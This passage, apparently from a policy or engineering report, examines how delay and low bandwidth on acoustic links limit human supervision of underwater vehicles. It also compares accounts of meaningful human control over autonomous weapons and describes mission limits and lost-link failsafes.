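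Operators can also make smaller movements. In *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery*, Lim, Richter and colleagues (2025) scaled down the surgeon's hand movements before passing them to the robot, which has much the same effect as reducing k in the model. The best scale at a given delay differed between operators, so a single setting would handicap some of them.

### Move and wait

When delays are long, people stop steering continuously. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, tested how a delay affected a simple task with a remote-controlled mechanical hand. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, then found that most operators adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy without being told to. They made one movement, waited to see its result, then made the next. This avoids the growing swings caused by correcting errors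 that no longer exist.

The price is time, and Ferrell could predict it accurately from runs without delay. In simplified form:

time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × round-trip delay

*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) confirmed the relation with a more capable mechanical arm. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg while a loop of video tape delayed their picture by 3.5 seconds. The delay affected the final, precise positioning most.

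*A Rate-Controlled Teleoperator Task With Simulated Transport Delays* (Pennington, 1983) describes a NASA experiment in which four people aligned a probe with a series of holes at delays of up to 2 seconds. At a delay of only a quarter of a second, they switched to moving and then waiting. Their times rose in proportion to the delay, but their accuracy did not suffer. Pennington had told them that accuracy mattered more than speed, whereas Chen and colleagues asked for both and saw both decline.

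These groups were tiny, but people in other studies keep using the same strategy. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* examined delays of up to 2.5 seconds for remote surgery. In the early trials, people began to move and pause, and the researchers had to set a time limit and a pace to prevent this.

Waiting out the delay does not work for every task. In *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024), operators fitted a sample into a slot as well with a round-trip delay of 1 second as with none. At 2 seconds, their success rate fell from 90 to 65 per cent because they felt the contact between sample and slot too late. With 20 runs at each delay, that drop is about five extra failures.

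Over a 10 km acoustic link, ten waits would add 133 seconds to a task, or 15 and a half minutes if the operator needed a new 10-kilobyte picture each time. An ROV can hover during the waits, but Autosub3 would travel about 160 m during each wait for a picture.

### Predictive displays and fast control on board

A predictive display shows an operator with delayed video an estimate of the remote machine's present state. In the version Sheridan (1984) describes, a computer draws a model of the remote arm over the delayed video. The model responds to each command at once, and the real arm appears in the same position one round trip later. This display reliably reduced the time taken for a variety of tasks at delays of 1 to 3 seconds. Verplank's display for undersea vehicles used the same idea.

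The computer can predict the machine's movement because it has the commands and a model of how the machine responds. It has much less information for predicting anything else in the scene. Black, Tirindelli and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound*, avoided this problem by choosing a scene that barely changes. A robot first scanned the whole area and sent the result to the operator's station. As the operator moved a hand controller, the station immediately displayed the matching slice of the stored scan and simulated the feel of the surface, while the real images arrived late. Fifteen volunteers tried the system on an artificial block at round-trip delays of 500 and 1,000 milliseconds. They worked as quickly and with as little effort as they did without delay, but not when the system simulated only touch.

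A similar display could help an operator inspect a fixed structure on the seabed after a first sonar survey, but it would not show a ship that arrived after the survey.

Software that generates video might in principle predict the whole scene. In *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) gave five publicly available video models, as released, the latest frames of simulated driving and had them generate the next eight, or about half a second. No model was accurate, stable and fast enough all at once. A model trained for the purpose might do better. But predicting across a 13.3-second round trip would take about 200 frames at the same rate, and another vessel can change course much more in 13 seconds than in half a second.

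The alternative is to hand fast control to the vehicle and leave slower decisions to the person. Sheridan (1993), in *Space teleoperation through time delay*, reviews 30 years of such work, from machines that adjust their own force when they touch something to higher levels of automation. Abdullah, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics*, report that modern ROVs can hold their position or avoid obstacles automatically, even though a cable connects them to their pilots. Iacoponi, Mankovskii and colleagues (2024), in *Wireless teleoperation of HSURF artificial fish in complex paths*, had an operator guide a robotic fish between underwater targets over an acoustic link, and found that sharing control with the fish coped best with the delay and limited bandwidth.

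The system then needs a limit on how long the vehicle can safely wait for a person. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, calculated this limit for an uncrewed aircraft on course to meet another aircraft, with a round-trip delay to its pilot of 0.2 to 10 seconds. Their software calculates a waiting time in advance for each combination of distance, height, speed and heading. It compares, second by second, the risk of waiting with the option of evading now, using assumed probabilities for what the other aircraft will do. If the pilot's command arrives within the waiting time, the software fits the pilot's intention into a safe manoeuvre. Otherwise, the aircraft evades on its own.

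In 10,000 simulated encounters, this increased the use of pilots' commands by about 16 per cent compared with the onboard system alone, and caused no near-collisions. The waiting times are reliable only if the assumed probabilities are accurate. Tabassum and Bai treat the other aircraft's turns as random, an assumption that would not hold for an enemy aircraft.

Giving the vehicle fast control takes the person out of decisions where the total delay is too long for them to intervene in time. The person then also cannot correct mistakes in the fast control itself, as with Autosub3 in the crevasse.

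### A small, old and selected picture

Low bandwidth would harm the operator's judgement even if the message arrived instantly, because it limits how much data the vehicle can send. The 10-kilobyte report in the example is one hundredth the size of a one-megabyte sonar image. The report is also 87 seconds old when the last of it arrives, and in that time an object moving at 10 knots will have travelled about 450 m. When the operator's command reaches the vehicle, the object will be about 630 m from where the operator saw it.

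A cable lets the pilot of an underwater vehicle choose where to look, but the view is still limited. Abdullah and colleagues compare using the usual single camera to looking through a "soda straw". The camera gives no view to the sides and a poor sense of depth, so pilots have to piece the scene together in their heads, which tires them and leaves them less aware of what is around the vehicle.

On a low-bandwidth acoustic link, software on the vehicle chooses most of what the operator sees, so the operator has little evidence that could contradict the software's conclusion or its selection. The software might send a small image of the unknown object, with a label such as "submarine" and a confidence percentage. If it failed to recognise a nearby fishing boat, the boat will not be in the image and the operator will have no reason to ask about it. Asking for another image would add a minute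 and a half.

### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. Rubber-stamping is approving a machine's proposals without really examining them. It can result from automation bias, but also from a lack of time or information.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's partly hidden wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

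In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. After adjusting for differences such as age and skill, the estimated chance of following wrong advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have been confident in their first answer.

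Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education may help people to use AI well. Their comparison of cadets with the public is imperfect, because they tested the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, which is close to chance. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was said to have "undergone extensive testing". This is less reassuring than the researchers suggest, because they had chosen at random whether the advice was right. A confidence percentage in a short acoustic report could influence an operator in the same way.

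The experiment was also easier for its participants than supervising over an acoustic link would be. They answered before they saw any advice, and in the easier rounds they could see enough to check it. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their measure of automation bias because, with one feature fully hidden, nobody could verify the answer. An operator who has only a small, selected image may often be unable to verify it either. The experiment also did not cover people who fail to act because no warning came, which is the more likely mistake when a vehicle decides what to report.

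Effort and time pressure can both worsen the effects of automation bias. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Under water, even a second look takes effort and time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, participants under time pressure gave the AI's answer more weight, so its mistakes did more damage, though automation bias did not become more frequent.

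The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result, and evidence of the bias was much weaker among experts doing tasks from their own jobs. This is a reason to expect trained naval operators to do better than the public, provided they have something to examine.

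Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of overreliance with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Distrust can also be dangerous. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under stress, rejected that identification.

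### When an approval is worth something

An approval adds information only if the operator is more likely to approve a correct proposal than a wrong one. Suppose a vehicle's proposals are correct 95 per cent of the time. An operator who refuses four out of five wrong proposals and one in ten correct ones reduces the share of mistakes among approved proposals from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. If the operator's picture is too poor to tell correct proposals from wrong ones, and they refuse one in ten of each, the share stays at 5 per cent.

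The two operators refuse similar shares of proposals, 13.5 per cent and 10 per cent. A navy could tell them apart by planting known mistakes in exercises, using images as small and as delayed as those the real link would deliver, and counting how many each operator catches. Operators who caught no more mistakes than expected by chance would delay each decision by two minutes without improving it.

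An operator's refusal has to arrive before the vehicle acts, so the vehicle must either wait for an answer or give the operator long enough to object. If it goes ahead whenever it receives no reply, a lost message has the same effect as an approval.

### Supervising several vehicles

Each additional vehicle needs some of the operator's attention and often has to share the same acoustic channel. When one person supervises three vehicles on the loop, as Landreth and Pfau assumed, each vehicle requests direction when it needs it. The operator can easily handle these requests if they arrive one at a time. But if three vehicles, all 10 km away, were ready to send the 10-kilobyte report from the example at the same moment, they would have to take turns on a single channel, and the third would get its answer after 4 minutes and 43 seconds. With 18 vehicles, Landreth and Pfau's figure for an operator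 out of the loop, the last would wait nearly 25 minutes.

With 64-bit reports, the bottleneck shifts from the channel to the operator. If the operator spent 30 seconds thinking about each vehicle, the last of three would wait 1 minute and 44 seconds and the last of 18 more than nine minutes. An operator could clear the queue faster by thinking less about each case, but that turns supervision into rubber-stamping. Vehicles are also likely to call at the same moment, because one event, such as an enemy's arrival, can affect them all.

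Tiredness limits how long a supervisor can stay ready to intervene. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, operators worked for about 62 minutes at a screen before they felt discomfort, but only 19 minutes in a virtual-reality headset. They were steering robots, which strains people differently from watching for rare events, but an underwater mission can last for days.

*FleetAgent* (2026) describes a system for driverless cars that uses compact messages to rank which vehicles are likely to need an operator, and quickly explains the situation. This makes good use of scarce operators, but if the system ranks a vehicle in trouble too low, the operator will be busy with the others and have no sign that anything is wrong.

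## What meaningful human control requires

The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is meant to exclude rubber-stamping. Article 36, a British campaign group, first used the phrase after a defence minister promised that people would always control the operation of British weapons. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that the Ministry of Defence had taken a weaker position in its own guidance. The ministry thought that an aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval, if its software properly assessed the legal rules.

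Article 36 (2016) bases the phrase "meaningful human control" on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer gives a signal, without understanding why, does not really have control either. Meaningful control therefore requires more than pressing a button on cue, and Article 36 deliberately left governments to negotiate how much more. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, observe that even supporters of the standard have not agreed on what it requires.

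The main accounts differ most over a machine that nobody can reach. Suppose a navy sends an armed AUV to patrol a square of sea 20 km across for twelve hours without communicating. Its orders are to attack any submarine whose sound matches a stored profile, and to hold fire while it can hear a fishing boat's engine nearby. The commander checked that the area was clear before launch, but knew that fishing boats cross it. In the ninth hour, the vehicle detects a matching submarine. A fishing boat is drifting above the submarine with its engine off, which the commander had not foreseen. The vehicle does not hear the boat, and attacks the submarine.

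### Control over each attack

In 2013, Article 36 set three conditions for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A person has to start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome. Setting the limits of a mission beforehand is "clearly not sufficient", because even a fully autonomous weapon would have limits set by a person.

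These conditions apply to each attack. One attack may hit several objects, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely thought about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. Richard Moyes, who wrote the 2016 paper, explains that the law of war requires people to judge each attack. If a whole operation could count as one attack, a commander could approve it as lawful even though it contained many unlawful acts.

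Moyes also expanded the conditions into four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the aim, the technology and the surroundings; timely human judgement and action, with "a potential for timely intervention"; and accountability.

The commander of the silent AUV could reply that the attack began at launch, with a positive human action. The attack would then last twelve hours and cover 400 square kilometres, and Moyes objects to this kind of stretching. Moyes reasons that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer time always mean less control, because people and objects come and go and the commander's own intentions may change. A fishing boat making 10 knots could have been 167 km away at launch and still have reached the submarine by the ninth hour.

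Moyes allows that people may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land, and writes only that a longer mission "may" need some capacity for intervention. By this argument, a twelve-hour mission in waters that fishing boats use needs a link, at least for contact with an operator before firing. A torpedo that runs for a few minutes could do without one. The link does not have to be good enough for steering. A collaborator of Moyes, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, stresses that the original idea never involved physical control of the weapon.

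The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, wants governments to limit how armed forces use autonomous weapons. ICRC (2021) recommends a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on weapons that apply force to people. For all others, it recommends a combination of limits on:

- the type of target, for example only objects that are military by nature;
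- the duration, area and scale of use, so that people can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack;
- the situation, for example only where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- the interaction between people and machine, to ensure effective supervision and timely intervention and deactivation.

ICRC (2026) restates these limits. The patrol is within the limit on targets, since a submarine is military by nature. It breaks the limit on situations, with or without a link, because the commander knew that civilian boats used the area. It also breaks the ICRC's requirement for supervision, which makes a link necessary because nobody can deactivate a vehicle they cannot reach.

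In 2021 the ICRC found that almost all autonomous weapons in use had an operator who could override them or switch them off in real time, and that most worked autonomously only for short periods. The silent AUV would depart from that practice. The ICRC lists the ability to continue an attack without communications among the military reasons for wanting autonomous weapons.

An earlier working paper, ICRC (2019), hints at a way to do without the link. It notes that safety standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars require supervision, intervention and deactivation, "or fail-safe". A vehicle that broke off its attack whenever its readings were doubtful would have a form of deactivation that did not depend on the link. This would not have helped the fishing crew, because the AUV detected nothing out of order.

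The power to intervene can also exist in name only. An essay on the ICRC's law and policy blog gives three reasons to expect this with autonomous weapons: people can take in only so much through an interface, the machine's output draws on a mass of data, and there is too little time once the machine identifies targets. On the patrol, the vehicle's software would also have chosen what the operator saw, so a request for approval would not have mentioned the boat. The request could have saved the boat only if the operator had another source of information, such as a radar picture of the surface.

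### An informed decision before launch

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, began with weapons that armed forces already use without controversy, and asked what makes human control over them meaningful. They arrived at three essential components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
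3. Design, testing and training ensure effective control over the use of the weapon.

None of these requires a way to call the weapon back. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaign group, had proposed in 2014 that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a way to stop the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody could ever recall a thrown stone, and that commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult. A standard that armies have hardly ever met cannot show what is new about autonomy. In their view, people still control a missile they cannot recall if they have been trained to know how it will behave and what its limits are.

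The silent AUV could therefore be under meaningful human control. Its commander made a conscious decision, and the remaining question is whether the commander knew enough about the fishing boats and the vehicle's acoustic sensing to launch it lawfully. A link would help keep that information up to date, but meaningful human control does not require one.

The comparison with older weapons is weakest on time. Little can change around a target in the few minutes that a torpedo runs, but the patrol lasts twelve hours. Horowitz and Scharre include time limits in a list of useful safeguards from American policy, but they do not say how old information can be and still be sufficient. A month later, at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, their think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015), offered the components as a way to understand control over weapons that are not autonomous,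 and took no position on whether governments should adopt the standard.

Merel Ekelhof doubts that a single operator has the kind of control people usually look for. Ekelhof made this argument in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), on the ICRC's blog, as part of research that included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, and developed it in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In the blog's example, an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Other people have chosen the compound, confirmed that it is a lawful target, estimated the harm to civilians and recommended the bombs. The pilot flies within range and presses the release when the computer suggests it, and satellite signals guide the bombs down. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or carries out a legal analysis, and is unlikely to see the target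 in that weather.

Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among many people, who exercise it at many points, sometimes before anyone has considered which weapon to use. The important question is therefore whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions about targets, not who pulls the trigger at one decisive moment. Ekelhof offers this as a way of looking at the problem, not a list of conditions. For the patrol, it means looking at the people who wrote the sound profile, estimated the risk to fishing boats, chose the area and agreed to twelve hours. A link gives people one more point at which they can exercise control.

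Others reject the idea that planning can do this much. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* holds that human input in earlier phases "cannot substitute" for control while the weapon is in use. The planners of the F-16 mission also had the advantage of picking out one particular compound that stayed where it was. The AUV's planners had only described a sound, so nobody picked out the submarine it attacked. When many people each contribute a little, it can also be hard to hold any one of them responsible. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) discuss this "problem of many hands" in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*.

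### Control as a response to human reasons

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account on a kind of control in which a system responds reliably to what people have reason to want. A thermostat gives its owner this kind of control, because the heating follows the temperature the owner chose even when the owner is out. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has a different kind, the power to intervene.

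Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to run into the street and help a stranger but be unable to act on it, so their decision-making does not respond to reasons as responsibility requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

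Tracking means that the system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices lie between the person and the effect. To do this, it must register the relevant facts. Under a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, the system would register children at the target if they were there, and would not if they were absent, so being right on one occasion is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow in the background, and would therefore have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

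Tracing means that the system's actions must lead back to the understanding of at least one person who helped to design, program, operate or deploy it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. Similarly, people trace a drunk driver's responsibility for a crash back to the decision to drink.

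At least one person must have both parts of this understanding. If the programmers know the machine's weaknesses but feel no responsibility for its use, while the commanders feel responsible but overestimate the machine, nobody meets the tracing condition and there is a responsibility gap.

The silent AUV fails on tracking because it responded to engine noise, much as the classifier responded to snow, while the commander's reason was to spare fishing crews. The missing link did not cause this failure. A vehicle that could also detect a drifting hull might have met the condition without sending or receiving any messages. Whether the patrol satisfies tracing depends on whether somebody knew that the vehicle could not detect a boat with its engine off, and accepted responsibility for sending it anyway.

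Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that a person in control need not be close to the effects in space or time. Their conditions therefore do not require a link as long as the relevant reasons stay the same. If a ceasefire began in the sixth hour, the commander would have an overwhelming new reason not to attack, and the vehicle could respond to it only if a message got through.

In *NATO's targeting process*, Roorda (2015) reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. Roorda argues that armed forces may lawfully use weapons without direct human input in many situations, if they follow steps like NATO's and people still decide when and how to use them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance, but doubt that following a procedure guarantees understanding. They cite a former war-crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to consider before using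 such a weapon. The list includes whether an enemy could tamper with the software and whether the staff could deactivate the weapon immediately.

Responsiveness is hard to measure because it concerns what a system would do in situations that have not occurred. If a vehicle correctly held fire in 300 independent trials with a fishing boat present, its testers could be 95 per cent confident that it would fail in no more than about 1 per cent of such cases. But if every boat in the trials had its engine running, the testers still would not know how the vehicle responds to boats with their engines off. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may need to set a "reasonable threshold" for reliability, but do not propose one.

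They also leave open whose reasons count, so two observers could agree on every fact about the patrol and still disagree about whether the vehicle was under control. Under their conditions, a commander can have meaningful control while knowingly using an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. They accept this result because that commander would clearly be to blame.

### What the control is for

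Much of the disagreement about links comes from disagreement about what control is for. Horowitz and Scharre want control to secure accountability, moral responsibility and safety against malfunctions. If the main aim is accountability, a commander who knowingly approves the orders can answer for the harm without a link. For safety, the vehicle's reliability matters most, and a link helps only if people can use it to correct mistakes in time. Lawful conduct depends more on current information, since a judgement about civilians made nine hours ago may no longer be true.

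Protecting human dignity is the most demanding purpose of human control. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) argues that people should decide on the use of force because they have reason and can apply principles and experience to a particular situation. Making a machine more accurate would not answer this argument. The ICRC shares the concern, but according to its *Autonomous weapons*, its proposed ban covers weapons that apply force directly to people rather than to objects, and a submarine counts as an object even if a hundred people are aboard.

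| Account | What control is for | Live link in the twelve-hour case | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Lawful judgement of each attack; accountability | Necessary, at least before firing | Approval may be nominal |
| ICRC | Protection of civilians; lawful conduct; humanity | Necessary, for supervision and deactivation | Supervisors may see too little, too late |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Accountability; moral responsibility; safety | Useful, for updating information | No limit on the age of information |
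| Ekelhof | Sound targeting decisions by the whole organisation | Useful, as one more point of control | Planning may not replace control in use |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Someone who is rightly responsible; avoiding unreasonable risk | Irrelevant, unless the relevant reasons change | Responsiveness is hard to measure |

### From conditions to design requirements

An engineer cannot build a vehicle from the instruction to "respond to human reasons". *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) therefore translates tracking and tracing into four properties of a system, using automated cars and hiring software as examples.

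The system needs an explicit "moral operational design domain", which defines where it can work and where it ought to. Carmakers already define the roads and weather in which their software may drive, and this domain adds moral limits. An AUV's designers could quite easily enforce limits on area, depth and hours, but "no danger to fishing crews" is much harder to program. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that moral boundaries will remain blurred, and want people to decide when the system should depart from them, but nobody can do that while an AUV is out of contact for twelve hours.

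Meaningful control also requires the people and the machine to have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. On the patrol, these were incompatible because the commander was thinking of boats and the software was checking for engines.

A further property concerns how much responsibility a person can fairly bear. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier research on people and machines, which amounts to:

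responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

During the silence, a duty officer ashore may have full authority to stop the AUV but no way to do so. By this rule, the officer should bear no responsibility for failing to stop it. The responsibility lies with the people who could still influence the outcome when they acted, such as those who wrote the orders and approved the launch. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that an operator with too little time or information can instead become the scapegoat for a badly designed system.

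The last property is a visible connection between what the machine does and the decisions of people who know they are responsible. For the AUV, this would mean a record of who approved the sound profile, what tests they relied on and who accepted the remaining risk. An investigator could check this record after the attack, but no one can check tracking itself.

These properties still do not give a navy a number to apply. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes assessing weapons by time, geography and discernment. A navy can measure time in hours and geography in kilometres, but it has no unit for discernment. Umbrello (2021) combines control through military planning with control through design, which at least makes it harder for planners and engineers to leave the problem to each other.

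Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control from real-time control. With prior control, people make a moral decision before the problem arises, when they have time to think but less accurate information. With real-time control, they decide when the problem arises, with better information if the link can deliver it, but perhaps without enough time. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. People have only prior control over a vehicle that is out of contact, so some writers would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command" as the standard for underwater vehicles.

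Van Diggelen and colleagues hold that people must make all the moral decisions, though a machine may carry out a decision that people have already made. A guided torpedo does this when it hits the target its crew chose. It is less clear whether people have already made the decision when a naval mine explodes on recognising a stored sound, or when an uncrewed boat has orders to neutralise anything its software classifies as a threat. The silent AUV is most like the mine, because people had decided which kind of submarine to attack but not whether to attack one with a fishing boat drifting above it.

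## Limits and instructions fixed before contact is lost

Before a vehicle loses contact, its operators have to put their decisions into a form that its software can check, such as "stay inside this square, go no deeper than 200 m and stop after twelve hours". Engineers combine such limits with a mission plan, which lists the vehicle's tasks in order, and with rules for when something goes wrong.

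*Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees* (Sprague, Özkahraman and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical plan for a survey from a ship. The vehicle moves to a safe distance and waits for the operator's "go" command. It then dives, calibrates its compass, switches on its instruments and waits at its target depth for an acoustic "continue" command. It starts the survey only after receiving that command, and surfaces for collection at the end. The operator gives both approvals while the vehicle is still near the ship, where the link is best.

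In Sprague and colleagues' design, the control software is a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks that the computer repeats at a fixed rate, always starting with safety. If the vehicle has no leak and no stuck propeller or fin, and is not too deep, the software checks whether the operator has said "continue", then whether new instructions have arrived, and only then carries on with the survey. Programmers can therefore add a complicated survey without weakening the safety checks. If the vehicle detects a leak, it drops a weight and heads for the surface, and it keeps rising even if the leak stops as the pressure falls. The researchers demonstrate the design with worked examples, not a sea trial.

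A plan can list either the actions a vehicle may take or the actions it may not. The choice matters when something unforeseen happens, because a vehicle limited only by a list of forbidden actions may do anything its planners forgot to forbid, while one with a list of permitted actions must stay within that list. A survey vehicle might be permitted to photograph, measure and change its route, but need its operator's approval before touching anything on the seabed.

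### Limits on area, depth and time

*The OpRegionV24 Behavior*, Benjamin's manual for control software from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes three nested boundaries. The vehicle should normally stay within the innermost. If it crosses the middle one, the software steers it back, and if it crosses the outermost, the software stops it. The gap between the outer two has to be wide enough for the vehicle to turn round. In one illustration, a vehicle turns too slowly and crosses the outermost boundary before it can get back.

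The same software stops a vehicle that goes too deep, comes too close to the seabed or exceeds its maximum mission time. Benjamin points out that the time limit also helps if the vehicle disappears, because searchers have a much smaller area to cover. A single false position reading could trigger a needless stop, so by default the software stops the vehicle only after it has been outside the outer boundary for half a second. An operator can reset the software after a stop, but only if a message can get through.

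By default, the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute in California (MBARI, 2024) keeps its vehicles at least 5 m above the seabed, no deeper than 200 m and at least 2 km from the shore, but planners can change these limits for each mission. In a script for a longer survey, MBARI sets an overall time limit of 48 hours and a 60-minute interval for surfacing to communicate, and advises starting almost every mission with these two settings.

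Limits also work with software that makes some of its own choices. MBARI's *Engineering/tritoncam_hockey_stop.tl* describes a mission in which one program looks for targets and chooses the depth at which to follow them. A separate program enforces the permitted depth range, which the search program cannot change.

### What twelve hours of silence allow

A vehicle moving at 3 knots covers about 5.6 km in an hour. After twelve hours of silence, it could be anywhere in a large circle around its last known position:

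radius = 5.56 km per hour × 12 hours ≈ 67 km

area = π × radius² ≈ 14,000 square km

A steady half-knot current in the vehicle's favour would increase the radius to 78 km and the area to about 19,000 square km. A supervisor who had set no limits would have to foresee what the vehicle might meet anywhere in that circle.

The area is proportional to the square of the time, so shortening the time reduces the area quickly. After four hours the radius is 22 km and the area is about 1,550 square km, a ninth of the original. Requiring the vehicle to return to its starting point within twelve hours halves how far away it can get and cuts the area to about 3,500 square km.

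An area limit can cut it further. The 20 km square of the armed patrol described earlier covers 400 square km, about 3 per cent of the circle. But other vessels can still enter the square, as the fishing boat did. A four-hour limit would also make this less likely, because a boat travelling at 10 knots could then reach the square only from within 74 km, instead of 222 km.

Neither limit restricts how much the vehicle does. A vehicle that needs ten minutes to collect each seabed sample could collect 72 in twelve hours, and if its software mistook living coral for bare rock, it could make that mistake 72 times. A cap of two samples would limit it to two such mistakes.

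The table adds one limit at a time, for a vehicle that starts at the centre of the square.

| Limits | Area within reach | Age of the supervisor's information at the end | Most samples possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve hours only | 14,000 km² | 12 hours | 72 |
| Twelve hours, 20 km square | 400 km² | 12 hours | 72 |
| Four hours, 20 km square | 400 km² | 4 hours | 24 |
| Four hours, 20 km square, cap of two | 400 km² | 4 hours | 2 |

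### How a vehicle recognises a lost link

A heartbeat is a short message that one end of a link sends at regular intervals to show that the link still works. The vehicle restarts a timer with each heartbeat and treats the link as lost if the timer runs out. The default time limit for underwater vehicles is five seconds in ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, part of the manual for a widely used autopilot. Operators choose in advance whether a vehicle that loses the link will do nothing, send a warning, switch off its motors, hold its depth or surface. If contact returns, the vehicle stays in its emergency mode and does not resume the mission by itself.

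A five-second lost-signal timer suits a vehicle on a cable. In *Safeguards against undesired behavior in tetherless AUTO mode over WiFi*, a post on a forum for underwater robots, cda describes switching the timer off because the vehicle lost its Wi-Fi signal every time it submerged. With the timer off, a mission that went wrong would stop only if a leak or another fault made the vehicle surface.

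An acoustic link needs less frequent heartbeats and a longer timer. One script from MBARI starts acoustic contact every two minutes. If an operator sent a heartbeat every minute and the water blocked 30 per cent of them at random, five in a row would go missing about once in every twelve-hour mission, although nothing was wrong, and ten in a row about once in 340 missions. But real losses come in clusters, and an outage can last tens of minutes, so even a ten-minute timer would cause false alarms. A 30-minute timer would cause fewer, but a vehicle moving at 3 knots would travel 2.8 km before it reacted.

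The timer also does not show why contact was lost. *Analysis of causation of loss of communication with marine autonomous systems* describes loss of communication as fundamental and difficult to diagnose. A shadow zone, a broken modem, jamming and a crash of the operator's computer can all stop messages from arriving in the same way. Changing depth might restore a link lost in a shadow zone, but it would not fix a broken modem.

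### Continue, wait, return, surface or shut down

Once the timer runs out, the vehicle needs an instruction it can follow without the link. Hamilton, Holdcroft and colleagues (2020) write in *Adaptable Underwater Networks* that AUVs hunting for mines or submarines usually abort the mission and return to a safe point where they can re-establish contact. This makes operations slower and more expensive, particularly when the link fails often.

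The vehicle can also try several responses in turn. *DesCert* (2022) describes such a sequence for a small drone. After three seconds without a heartbeat, the drone flies to an agreed emergency point and hovers there for five seconds while it tries to reconnect. If it can't reconnect, it returns to its launch site and ends the mission. If it reconnects, it carries on, but a third loss of contact also sends it home.

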